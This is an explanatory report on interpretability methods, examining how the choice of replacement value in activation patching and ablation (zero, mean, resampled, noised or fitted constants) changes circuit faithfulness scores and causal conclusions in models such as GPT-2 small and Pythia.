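# How the choice of intervention magnitude shapes causal claims in interpretability

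## What an intervention on a model's activations is

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes in terms of its internal parts. Much of its evidence comes from interventions, in which a researcher runs a language model on some text, changes a value inside the model partway through the computation, and measures the effect on the output. Researchers intervene because a part of a model may carry information that nothing later in the computation uses, so observing the part isn't enough to show whether the output depends on it.

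In such an experiment, the researcher has to choose a value to replace the original. It might be zero, an average over many texts, the value the same part of the model takes on a different text, or a reversed or exaggerated version of the original. The measured effect can depend on this choice, and so can the causal claim the researcher draws from it.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of several hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in some large ones. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework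 for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and the layers affect one another through it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model gives it of coming next.

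Two kinds of component add to the stream. Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head takes information from the stream at some positions, in proportions it computes for each text, and adds it to the stream at another. The heads in one layer work in parallel, and their outputs add up. MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks apply a non-linear function to the stream at each position separately. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and much of this literature studies, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. An activation is the vector or number that any of these parts computes on a given input.

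The additive structure makes it easy to intervene. A head's output is one term in a sum, so a researcher can remove or replace it without changing the other terms already there. The downstream effects are less simple, because every later component takes the altered sum as its input and may respond to it non-linearly.

### Features

Heads and MLP blocks are large units, and each tends to play many unrelated roles. Sparse autoencoders offer a finer division. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations to rebuild each activation out of a few items from a very long list. The items are features. Written out, the reconstruction of an activation h is

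h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant vector, each d is a fixed direction, and each a is the strength of that feature on the current token. The strengths are never negative, and most of them are zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The remainder lies outside every feature, so an intervention on features does not reach it.

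Many features respond to something a person can name. One in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and *Evaluating feature steering* (Anthropic, 2024) reports that turning this feature up made the model talk about the bridge. Transcoders produce features of the same general kind. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP block and reproduces the block's output, rather than rebuilding an activation from itself. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a variant of the transcoder to trace how features influence one another on a single prompt.

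### Overwriting an activation

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the basic experiment, activation patching, which needs two similar prompts that lead the model to behave differently. The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the second and overwrites one chosen activation with the saved one. The rest of the second run continues from there. The output typically falls somewhere between what the two prompts would have produced on their own, and the researcher measures where in that range it falls. Repeating the procedure for every head or every layer shows which ones matter. Ablation, a related method, overwrites an activation with a value meant to remove its contribution, and that value need not come from a second prompt.

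The standard test case is indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as this one:

*When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to*

The right continuation is "Mary". This is the clean input, the prompt that elicits the behaviour under study. A corrupted input is a similar prompt, altered so that the right answer differs:

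*When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to*

Now the answer is "John". Only one word has changed, so both prompts have the same grammar, mention the same store, and call for a name next. Patching between the two runs can therefore pick out the parts of the model that track who is giving to whom. It will miss any part that responds to both prompts alike, even if the task depends heavily on it.

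A second kind of corruption replaces all the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues call these prompts the ABC distribution. No name occurs twice, so there is no single right answer, and patching from these prompts also disturbs the parts of the model that detect a repeated name. IOI is a small task in an old model, but it is still in use, and *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most common benchmark for methods that locate behaviour in a model.

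### Measuring the output

The usual measure for IOI is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one ("Mary" minus "John" for the clean prompt above). Over 100,000 IOI prompts, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The correct name's probability averaged only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to other words.

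Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to other measures for two main reasons. It isolates the choice between Mary and John from the general expectation of a name, because a component that raises the scores of all names equally leaves it unchanged. It is also close to a linear function of the residual stream, which suits a model whose components add their outputs to that stream. Probability is not linear in this way, so a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. However, the logit difference also rises when the wrong answer's logit falls, even if the right answer's logit stays the same, and a patch that merely damages a corrupted run can cause this. Looking at the two logits separately shows whether this has happened.

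### Noising and denoising

Patching can be done in either direction. In noising, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and replaces an activation with the one from the corrupted prompt. If the logit difference falls, the clean activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour. In denoising, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and patches in a clean activation. If the model goes back to answering "Mary", that activation was sufficient to restore the behaviour.

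Noising and denoising often give results that differ by more than their sign. Heimersheim and Nanda show why with a toy circuit in which a component C responds only if A and B both carry the clean signal. Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, so noising identifies both as important. Denoising A alone does not restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted. If C instead responds when either A or B carries the signal, denoising either one restores the behaviour, while noising either one leaves it intact because the other still carries the signal. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that, in general, the two procedures estimate different causal quantities.

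A component can also be "sufficient" in a denoising experiment even if it couldn't do the task without other components. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's toy examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the score for "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, but the neuron's clean activation was computed from the head's clean output, so the patch includes the head's contribution.

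### Circuits and faithfulness

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, and the connections between them, that a researcher proposes is responsible for some behaviour. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues has 26 attention heads. On their account, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others direct attention away from the repeated name, and name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

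To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour remains. That amount is the circuit's faithfulness. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write it for IOI as a share:

faithfulness = 100% × (logit difference with everything outside the circuit ablated) / (logit difference of the full model)

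A score of 100% means that the circuit's logit difference equals the full model's, and a score above 100% means that it is larger. A negative score means that the circuit gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the heads outside their circuit with their averages over the ABC distribution and did not ablate the MLP blocks. The logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, which gives a faithfulness of 87%. Some papers instead report the gap between the two logit differences, so zero is the best score and larger numbers are worse.

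High faithfulness does not show that a circuit includes everything the model uses for a task. Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit that left out two of their groups of heads, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's. They therefore added two criteria. A circuit is complete if it and the full model still behave alike after the same components are removed from both, and minimal if every component in it makes a difference under some such removal. The smaller circuit did visibly worse on completeness, but a targeted search also found sets of heads whose removal made the larger circuit's logit difference differ from the model's by as much as 3.09.

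### A common notation

Papers on patching, feature interventions and steering use different symbols for closely related operations, and sometimes the same symbol for different operations, so this report uses its own notation. In each formula below, a prime marks the value after the intervention.

Replacement: h' = h + λ(r − h)

Here h is the original activation, r is the reference value, and λ is the strength. At λ = 0 the activation is unchanged, and at λ = 1 the reference value replaces it. Zero ablation sets r to zero; noising sets h to the clean activation and r to the corrupted one. Most studies use only λ = 1, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues used intermediate values, moving the activations of several IOI heads step by step from their clean to their corrupted values. Above 1, the intervention moves the activation past the reference value.

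Feature scaling: a' = M·a

Here a is a feature's activation and M is the multiplier. Ameisen and colleagues use M in the same sense and set it to −1 in many of their experiments, which changes the activation from a to −a.

Steering: h' = h + α·v

Here v is a direction and α is the steering coefficient. The sign of α determines the intervention's purpose. In *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), v points towards examples of some behaviour, so a positive α elicits the behaviour and a negative one suppresses it. The size of α means little unless we know the length of v. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) therefore scales each feature's direction to length one before adding it.

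The three formulas overlap. If the reference value is zero, replacement becomes h' = (1 − λ)h, which is multiplication by M = 1 − λ. The same holds for a single feature, with a in place of h. Removing a feature (M = 0) therefore corresponds to λ = 1, and reversing it (M = −1) corresponds to λ = 2, which moves the activation twice as far as removal does. A feature with activation a and direction d contributes a·d to the stream, so multiplying its activation by M adds (M − 1)·a·d, which is the same as steering along d with α = (M − 1)·a.

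Take a feature with activation 4 and a direction d of length one:

| Multiplier M | Strength λ (with r = 0) | New activation | Change to the stream | Equivalent α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | none | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −4d | −4 |
| −1 | 2 | −4 | −8d | −8 |
| 5 | −4 | 20 | +16d | +16 |

These equivalences hold for one token at a time. On a token where the same feature has an activation of zero, multiplying it by M = 5 adds nothing, while steering with α = 16 still adds 16d. Clamping sets a feature to a fixed value everywhere, so clamping this feature to 20 adds 16d where its activation was 4 and 20d where it was zero. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses α for the value to which it clamps a feature, not for a steering coefficient as defined here.

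Suppose a researcher sets this feature to M = −1 on the Mary and John prompt, which subtracts 8d, and the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 0.5. If the output were a linear function of the stream, the researcher could calculate the effect of any other M from this one measurement. Removing the feature would lower the logit difference by 1.5, and M = 5 would raise it by 6. But attention, MLP blocks and the normalisation steps between layers are non-linear, so removing the feature could lower the logit difference by close to 3, or by almost nothing.

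The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes the words "under specified interventions" in its definition of a circuit claim. Miller and colleagues argue that the task a circuit performs cannot be separated from the ablation that tests it. If they are right, a measured effect is always the effect of a particular change to a particular activation. Researchers want to make claims about what a component does, so they need to establish which of those claims follow from an effect measured at one chosen value.

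## What zero, mean, resample and fitted replacement values each remove

At full strength (λ = 1), the rest of the model receives the replacement value r that the researcher chose. Every choice of r removes some information from the activation. Most choices also leave some of it in place, and some add new information.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) lists four replacement values: zero, a mean, the activation on a noised copy of the input, and the activation on a different input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes a fifth, the constant that damages the output least.

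An invented example shows how these differ. Suppose an attention head writes a single number to the residual stream. It writes 11 on every prompt whose answer is "Mary" and 9 on every prompt whose answer is "John", and the two kinds of prompt are equally common. The gap between 11 and 9 carries the name. The 10 that both prompts share says nothing about the name, though later components may rely on it. On a Mary prompt, the five choices work out as follows:

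| Ablation | Replacement value r | r in the example | What later components receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | Neither the shared 10 nor the name |
| Mean | The average activation over the reference distribution | 10 | The shared 10 without a name |
| Resample | The activation on another input from the reference distribution | 9, if that input is a John prompt | The shared 10 and the wrong name |
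| Gaussian noise | The activation on the same input, with noise added to its token vectors | Unpredictable | An unknown part of both |
| Optimal | The constant that minimises the average loss | Depends on the later components | Whichever single number harms the output least |

### Zero

Zero ablation is the easiest to run because it needs no reference inputs. It deletes the component's entire output, including the part that is the same on every input. This suits a researcher who wants to know what a model needs to produce a behaviour from nothing. Miller and colleagues recommend it for those who want the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, as well as the one that selects which name.

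Zero rarely represents the absence of information, because training adjusts later components to a residual stream that already includes the ablated component's usual output. If that output is always close to 10, then 0 is as far from normal as 20 would be, and the later components have not been trained to treat it as a missing signal. Heimersheim and Nanda slightly prefer the mean because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

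Some networks are exceptions because they learn to cope with zeros through dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network. Li and Janson consider retraining models with dropout so that zero would mean "no information". They decide against it because retraining produces a different model from the one under study and rewards the network for spreading each computation over many components, which makes behaviour harder to locate. Sparse autoencoder features are another exception. Most of them are zero on any given token, so setting one to zero gives it a value it often has anyway.

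Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, plotted how often single neurons inside attention heads take each value. Most neurons' values are distributed roughly symmetrically around zero, so their mean is close to zero, while a minority are centred elsewhere. For a whole head, the mean can be far from zero. The post *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* describes a head where zero ablation cut a feature's activation by 57% and mean ablation raised it by 7%.

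Zero ablation still requires choosing which token positions to overwrite. Li and Janson begin every prompt with the same padding token and do not ablate the activations at that position. Those activations are identical for all prompts, so zeroing them would remove no information about the input. It could still disrupt the model, because attention heads may attend to the first position when no other token provides a strong signal.

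Researchers still use zero ablation when they have no better replacement value. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, offers it for cases with no contrasting pair of inputs, but its documentation warns that zero is out of distribution by construction.

### Mean

Mean ablation removes whatever varies across the reference distribution and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of distribution determines what is removed. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over IOI prompts still carries the signal that some name occurs twice, and loses only which one. An average over the ABC prompts, where all three names differ, carries the signal that no name repeats. An average over ordinary web text would lose most of what IOI prompts have in common, including the expectation that a name comes next. A commenter on Miller and colleagues'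 post about their results suggested that such an average would serve the same purpose as zero ablation, and that the term "mean ablation" is underspecified until the researcher names a dataset. Miller and colleagues agreed that their wording had been imprecise.

The researcher also has to decide whether to average at each token position separately or over all positions together. A separate mean for each position keeps whatever is constant there, such as the fourth word always being a name. Li and Janson computed their means this way over 20,000 prompts, but few IOI prompts reach the later positions. At the last position of the longest prompt, the average comes from that prompt alone, so it equals the activation it should replace. They therefore pooled all the positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. Miller and colleagues suspect that means over small samples also retain traces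 of the few prompts behind them and so push the model towards particular wrong answers.

A mean may be a vector that no input produces. In the invented example, the head writes 9 or 11 but never the mean, 10. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) object to mean ablation partly for this reason in *Causal scrubbing*, which sets out a method for testing explanations of a network by resampling. Training doesn't constrain how the model responds to values it never encounters, so the effect on performance can be arbitrary. They imagine a model that predicts a quantity and happens to predict higher when one of its modules is set to its mean. Suppose the module is irrelevant to the data being tested. If the model's predictions for those data are usually too high, mean ablation raises them further and the module looks useful, whereas if they are usually too low, mean ablation improves them and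 the module looks harmful.

According to Li and Janson, no constant replacement has a lower average error than the mean if the output is a linear function of the activation and the error is the squared distance from the original output. Where the later computation is strongly non-linear, the mean can be an arbitrarily poor replacement.

Pochinkov and colleagues propose peak ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with its most common value instead of its mean. They sort each neuron's activations into narrow bins and take the midpoint of the fullest one. A neuron with two peaks then gets a value near one of them rather than a rare value in between. After ablating a random half of the attention neurons in the language model Mistral 7B, they measured next-token accuracy of 51.3% with peak values, 49.7% with means and 48.0% with zeros, against 60.1% for the intact model. In an image classifier,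 however, the differences between the three methods were not statistically significant.

### Activations from other inputs

Resample ablation takes the replacement value r from a run on another input, so r is always a value the component can produce. McGrath and colleagues think this is probably the most principled of the four values they list, because natural activations have properties, such as a few unusually large coordinates, that an artificial vector may lack. But the rest of the run still comes from the original input, so the combination may be one that no text would produce.

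As with the Mary and John prompts, the patch keeps whatever the two prompts share, so the choice of the other prompt determines what the experiment deletes. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching in activations from "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes the language but keeps the landmark, which shows where the model represents the language. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language, which points to the components that recall facts about the landmark.

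This control over the deleted information depends on the two prompts lining up token by token. Li and Janson give the pair "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts every later token by one position, so patching from the second prompt into the first puts the activation for "a" at the position of "city", and the activation for "city" at the position of "in". Sentence templates that differ in structure cause the same mismatch at nearly every position. For behaviours whose prompts are less regular than IOI's, there may be no well-matched prompt.

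A resampled value also brings in the other input's answer. Miller and colleagues show this with a task in which Pythia 2.8B has to name an athlete's sport, choosing among football, baseball and basketball. Replacing all the model's activations with means removed the answer, so the model was right about 33% of the time, as it would be if it guessed at random. When the replacements came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, they supplied a wrong answer, and the model was right 0% of the time.

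Gaussian noise was an early way to get a corrupted run without writing a second prompt. The researcher adds random numbers to the vectors of the key tokens, such as "Eiffel Tower", and lets the model compute its activations from there. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, say the noise usually has three times the standard deviation of the token vectors. They also note the drawback that a noised prompt has no definite answer. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum gives "Rome" as the wrong token for a logit difference, but adding noise doesn't provide a specific city to use.

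The amount of information that noise deletes is also hard to control. A noised vector still depends on the original, so some of its information can survive. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a noise level only slightly below the usual one can let the model recover the right answer. Li and Janson compared noise with a fitted constant on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. The average probability of the correct answer was 30.6% in the intact model, 12.3% when they added noise to the subject's token vectors, and 8.7% when they replaced those vectors with the constant.

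### How the ablation helps to define the task

If replacing activations with zero deletes what all inputs share and resampling them keeps it, the two methods can identify different parts of a model as necessary for a task, even when the model's workings are fully known. Miller and colleagues show this with X-Proportion, a tiny transformer. A tool called Tracr compiled a short program into its weights, without any training, so researchers know exactly what each part does.

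The program reads a string of characters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the string y, x, z, x, w the outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. Two of the model's components do nothing, which leaves the input, one MLP block, one attention head and the output. The disagreement concerns a single edge, the direct connection from the input to the head. This edge carries both the character at each position and the position itself, but the head uses only the position.

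Resampling that edge replaces its activation with the one from the string z, w, w, y, x. This changes the characters, which the head does not use, but not the positions, because the third character is in third place in every string. The output stays exactly the same, so under resampling the edge does not belong in the circuit. Zeroing the edge removes the position information as well as the characters. Without the position information, the head cannot pick out the earlier characters and the output goes wrong, which would put the edge in the circuit.

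Conmy and colleagues had earlier used this model to test three algorithms that search for circuits automatically. They defined the correct circuit as the edges that matter under zero ablation, but the algorithms used resampling, and none fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit as the edges that matter under resampling, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly. They had also changed two of the algorithms to ablate edges instead of whole components, so the new definition does not explain the whole improvement in those two. The third algorithm, ACDC, already worked on edges.

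Neither version of the X-Proportion circuit is a mistake. One shows what the model needs to compute the proportion from nothing, and the other shows what it needs once the positions are given. Miller and colleagues therefore conclude that the task cannot be separated from the ablation, because a set of prompts does not define an optimal circuit by itself.

The same choice arises in much larger models. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* (Caples, Nainani et al., 2025) looked for circuits of sparse autoencoder features in a Google model with 9 billion parameters. In one task, the model reads a few lines of Python that look up a name in a dictionary, and must predict the stored value, or the error message if the name is missing. Every prompt is Python code, so features that respond to Python are active on all of them. When asked why they used mean ablation, the researchers replied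 that it leaves these "is python" features at their usual level, so the circuit can omit them. With zero ablation, the circuit would have to include every feature the task needs, including generic ones.

Caples and colleagues report that one circuit reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features. A circuit can be that small partly because the means supply everything the prompts have in common. Using a mean for each token position also requires prompts that follow a template, so that each position plays the same role in every prompt. Caples and colleagues say that without a template they would have to use zero ablation.

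A commenter on Miller and colleagues' post argued that their conclusion does not make the choice of ablation a matter of taste, because there is a correct ablation for any clear enough question. In the commenter's view, researchers should use zero ablation to ask what reproduces the behaviour from scratch, resampling to ask about typical behaviour over some distribution, and the most damaging replacement they can find to ask about worst-case behaviour. This leaves no question for which mean ablation is the correct choice, and the commenter asked whether anyone would want it except as an approximation to resampling that requires less computation.

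Miller and colleagues accepted the first part and said it was what they had meant. They rejected the second. They replied that replacing an activation takes the same compute whether the new value is a mean or comes from another prompt, and that one reason to prefer the mean is that a resampled value biases the model towards one particular wrong answer. The commenter then explained that the comparison was with a procedure that needs more compute, which runs the model with activations from many inputs and averages the results. A mean and a single resampled value would both approximate that procedure with less compute.

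McGrath and colleagues distinguish mean ablation, which inserts the average activation, from resampling, which, done properly, averages the effects of many activations. The two agree if the output is linear in the activation but may differ otherwise. Suppose a later component in the invented example computes the squared distance of the head's output from 10. The result is 1 on every real prompt, so the average under resampling is also 1, but inserting the mean gives 0. In this case, mean ablation doesn't approximate the average effect of resampling.

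Averaging over many inputs also weakens the objection about bias, though it doesn't remove it. The 0% accuracy in the sports task depended on always choosing a second athlete who played a different sport. If athletes were drawn at random from the three sports, about a third of the draws would bring in the correct sport, and accuracy should return to roughly 33%, the same as with means. But with means the model would be close to guessing on every run, while with resampled activations it would be confidently right on some runs and confidently wrong on the rest. A measure that penalises confident errors would therefore still show far more damage from resampling.

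### Constants fitted to do the least damage

Li and Janson build their method on that difference. They consider a classifier with two inputs, x and x′, that relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. Without the component's information, a sensible classifier would give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the activation from x′ during a run on x, the classifier assigns probability 1 to the wrong label, and the loss is infinite. The component held the same information in both cases, so the extra loss comes from the misleading value the researcher inserted.

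They call the loss of information deletion and the misleading part spoofing. Spoofing can make the model treat one input as though it were another. It can also give later components information that conflicts with the rest of the run, which leads to states that training never prepared the model for. A measure of a component's importance, they argue, should count only deletion. They phrase the underlying question as the best performance the model could have achieved without the component, and their answer is optimal ablation:

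r = the constant a that minimises the average of L(output with the activation set to a, original output)

Here L is the loss. In the IOI experiments it is the KL divergence, which measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the original ones and is zero when they match. There is no formula for the best constant, so the search starts from the mean and improves it step by step with gradient descent.

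A short proof supports using this constant. An ablation is total if the replacement value is independent of the current input, as zero, the mean and a value from a randomly drawn input all are. The expected loss of any total ablation is an average of the losses at fixed constants, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest value. Optimal ablation therefore gives the lowest loss of any total ablation. It also leaves no more information about the input than the others do, so Li and Janson attribute any additional loss under the others to spoofing. The proof does not cover a value from a matched corrupted prompt, because that prompt shares most of its words with the original and may give away some of the answer.

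To see how large the additional loss is, they ablated each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small in turn on IOI prompts:

| Replacement value | Average increase in loss | Optimal ablation's increase as a share of this one (median component) | Rank correlation with a matched ABC prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
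| Another IOI prompt at random | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over ABC prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Matched ABC prompt | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

The proof guarantees that the optimal constant does less damage than zero, the means and the random prompt, at least on the data used to fit it. The experiment shows how much less. By this measure, for the median component, about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation and almost nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation comes from the replacement value rather than the missing information. For the matched ABC prompt, the replacement value accounts for only about a tenth, yet the average damage is still more than eight times as large as with the optimal constant. The difference must therefore come mostly from the half of the components where missing information accounts for less than the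 median share of the damage.

The gaps persist for whole circuits. Li and Janson searched for circuits of 1,000 edges, out of more than 32,000 in their description of GPT-2 small, and ablated everything outside them. The best IOI circuit found with optimal constants had 32% less loss than the best found with matched ABC prompts, 62% less than with means and 88% less than with random prompts. They also compared the circuit that Wang and colleagues worked out by hand with the best ones found by algorithm. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss than the handmade one. Under the other ablations, circuits with fewer edges than the handmade one had 84% to 85% less loss. Li and Janson take this as evidence for their measure, reasoning that a circuit based on careful study of the mechanism should score well. That argument is convincing only if the handmade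 circuit is nearly right.

The factual recall experiments corrupted the subject, restored the original activations of a few layers, and measured how much of the lost probability came back. With a fitted constant as the corruption, restoring the best group of five attention layers at the final token recovered 42.6%. With noise, the best group recovered 20.2%. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise, so recovery differed more between layers with the constant. However, the constant was chosen to make recovery as complete as possible, which favours high peaks.

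Optimal ablation is impractical for searches that test thousands of candidate circuits one after another, because the best constant depends on which other components are ablated and would have to be refitted for each candidate. Li and Janson could not use it with ACDC for this reason. Optimal ablation also doesn't remove spoofing entirely, because a component that always carries strong, exact information may have no neutral value.

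A more serious worry is that a fitted constant could improve the model's performance instead of only removing information. A commenter on *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* warns that anyone who zeroes or mean-ablates many parts of a large network can get almost any result by choosing parts whose effects cancel out. Fitting the constants as well gives the researcher more freedom to produce such a cancellation. Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may activate mechanisms the model doesn't normally use for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because unused duplicates would waste the model's capacity. However, McGrath and colleagues found later layers compensating for ablated ones in a 7-billion-parameter model, and remarked that this looks like a waste of parameters.

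Chan and colleagues describe a model that normally relies on modules M1 and M2. Dropout during training has taught it to use a third module, M3, whenever M2 is at zero, with almost no loss of performance. Zeroing M2 therefore makes it look irrelevant. Resampling M2 does not trigger the switch to M3, so performance falls and M2 looks important. Chan and colleagues count this in favour of resampling. Optimal ablation would also make M2 look irrelevant, since its fitted constant must perform at least as well as zero. That result correctly answers Li and Janson's question of how well the model could do without M2, but it would mislead a researcher who wants to know whether the intact model uses M2.

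## How much published results change with the replacement value

Replacing an activation with zero, its mean or a resampled value removes different information in each case, so the choice could change an experiment's conclusion. Several studies have run the same experiment with more than one replacement value. Some of their findings held, while others weakened, disappeared or changed direction.

### The 87% score of the IOI circuit

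In an early systematic test, Miller and colleagues listed six choices behind every faithfulness score: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or the connections between them, what replacement value to use, which token positions to overwrite, whether to noise or denoise, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same six choices.

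Miller and colleagues then kept the IOI circuit fixed and varied the test. Wang and colleagues had got a score of 87% by ablating whole heads with ABC means everywhere except at the token positions where the circuit gives them a role. The score fell when Miller and colleagues used activations from individual ABC prompts instead of means, but the drop was statistically significant only when they ablated whole heads, not single connections. The score also fell consistently when they ablated at every token position instead of only at the positions the circuit specifies.

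Ablating connections instead of heads had the opposite effect. Ablating a head changes what every later component receives from it, whereas ablating a connection changes what only one of them receives. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating heads, so a head in the circuit could still pass information along connections outside it. When Miller and colleagues ablated those connections too, the score rose substantially, and with the specified token positions the median was well above 100%. They find this concerning because that version of the test matches the original hypothesis most closely. If a circuit separates the two names more strongly than the full model does, the model must contain something outside the circuit that narrows the gap.

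Faithfulness also rose steadily with the number of ABC prompts averaged to compute the mean, and Wang and colleagues had used only about seven for each sentence template. Faithfulness was higher for prompts that begin with the repeated name ("John and Mary … John") than for prompts that begin with the other name.

The order of averaging and dividing also changed the result. Wang and colleagues averaged across prompts before dividing, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher percentages when they divided first. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 5 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 4 and 0.3. Averaging first gives 2.15/2.55, or 84%, whereas dividing first gives 80% and 300%, which average 190%.

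Scores for individual prompts varied widely. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. These extreme scores probably come from prompts where the full model's logit difference is close to zero, like the second prompt in the example. Miller and colleagues warn that a circuit can match the model on average because very high and very low scores cancel out.

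### Two more circuits under the same test

Miller and colleagues repeated the exercise on a circuit in a four-layer attention-only model. Given a Python function and the start of its documentation, the model has to predict which argument the documentation describes next. The researchers who found this circuit had tested it by resampling whole heads and measuring how often the correct argument got the highest logit. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the circuit scored much better with mean values than with resampled ones. They conclude that the original researchers might have trusted their circuit less if they had resampled the connections, and more if they had replaced them with means.

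Token positions also had a large effect on this circuit, but in the opposite direction from IOI. Keeping the circuit only at its specified positions gave low scores, which suggests that much of its computation happens at other positions in the prompt.

The third circuit comes from the task of naming an athlete's sport. With resampled values it was right 0% of the time, no better than the model with everything resampled. With means it did much better. The resampling result alone doesn't show that the circuit plays no part in recalling the sport, because the original study aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit.

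Resampling gave lower scores than means for all three circuits, though possibly for different reasons. In the sports task, the resampled values introduce a wrong answer. The documentation task is similar, because its list of wrong answers includes argument names from the corrupted prompt. This explanation fits IOI less well, because the names in the ABC prompts are chosen independently of the clean prompt, so these prompts seldom favour either of the two names in the logit difference.

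### An advantage of two percentage points

The replacement value changed a circuit's score in the studies above, and it can also determine whether a small difference between circuits counts as a finding. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, asked whether a language model uses different circuits for rare and common words. In their copying task, a prompt consists of five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model has to produce the target. They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and added a control group that mixes the bands.

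They extracted circuits with ACDC, which removes a connection if resampling it barely changes the output. They did this three times for each of the five groups in each of five Pythia models, open language models ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The 75 circuits differed in structure from group to group, which a reader could easily take as evidence of separate mechanisms.

To test this, they started with the connections found in all five groups' circuits, added those found in only one group's circuit, and measured how much accuracy rose on that group's words and on the other groups' words. Specialised connections should raise accuracy far more on their own group's words, but under resampling the difference was small. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on the group's own words and by 73.3 points on the others.

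The small remaining advantage was statistically significant in all five models, so Makou and colleagues checked it with two other ablations. The table shows the advantage in percentage points, calculated from the accuracies they report:

| Model | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Pythia 160M | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Pythia 410M | 1.6 | 6.8 | −0.1 |
| Pythia 1B | 2.8 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
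| Pythia 1.4B | 2.3 | 4.8 | 0.1 |

The advantage nearly disappears under zero ablation, and under mean ablation it is no longer significant in any model. Makou and colleagues conclude that the advantage appears to result from resampling rather than real specialisation.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Under zero ablation, the circuits in the three largest models got almost every prompt wrong, so their accuracy was too low to show much of an advantage. The clearest case is the 160M model, where the added connections still raised accuracy by 12.7 points, equally for all groups.

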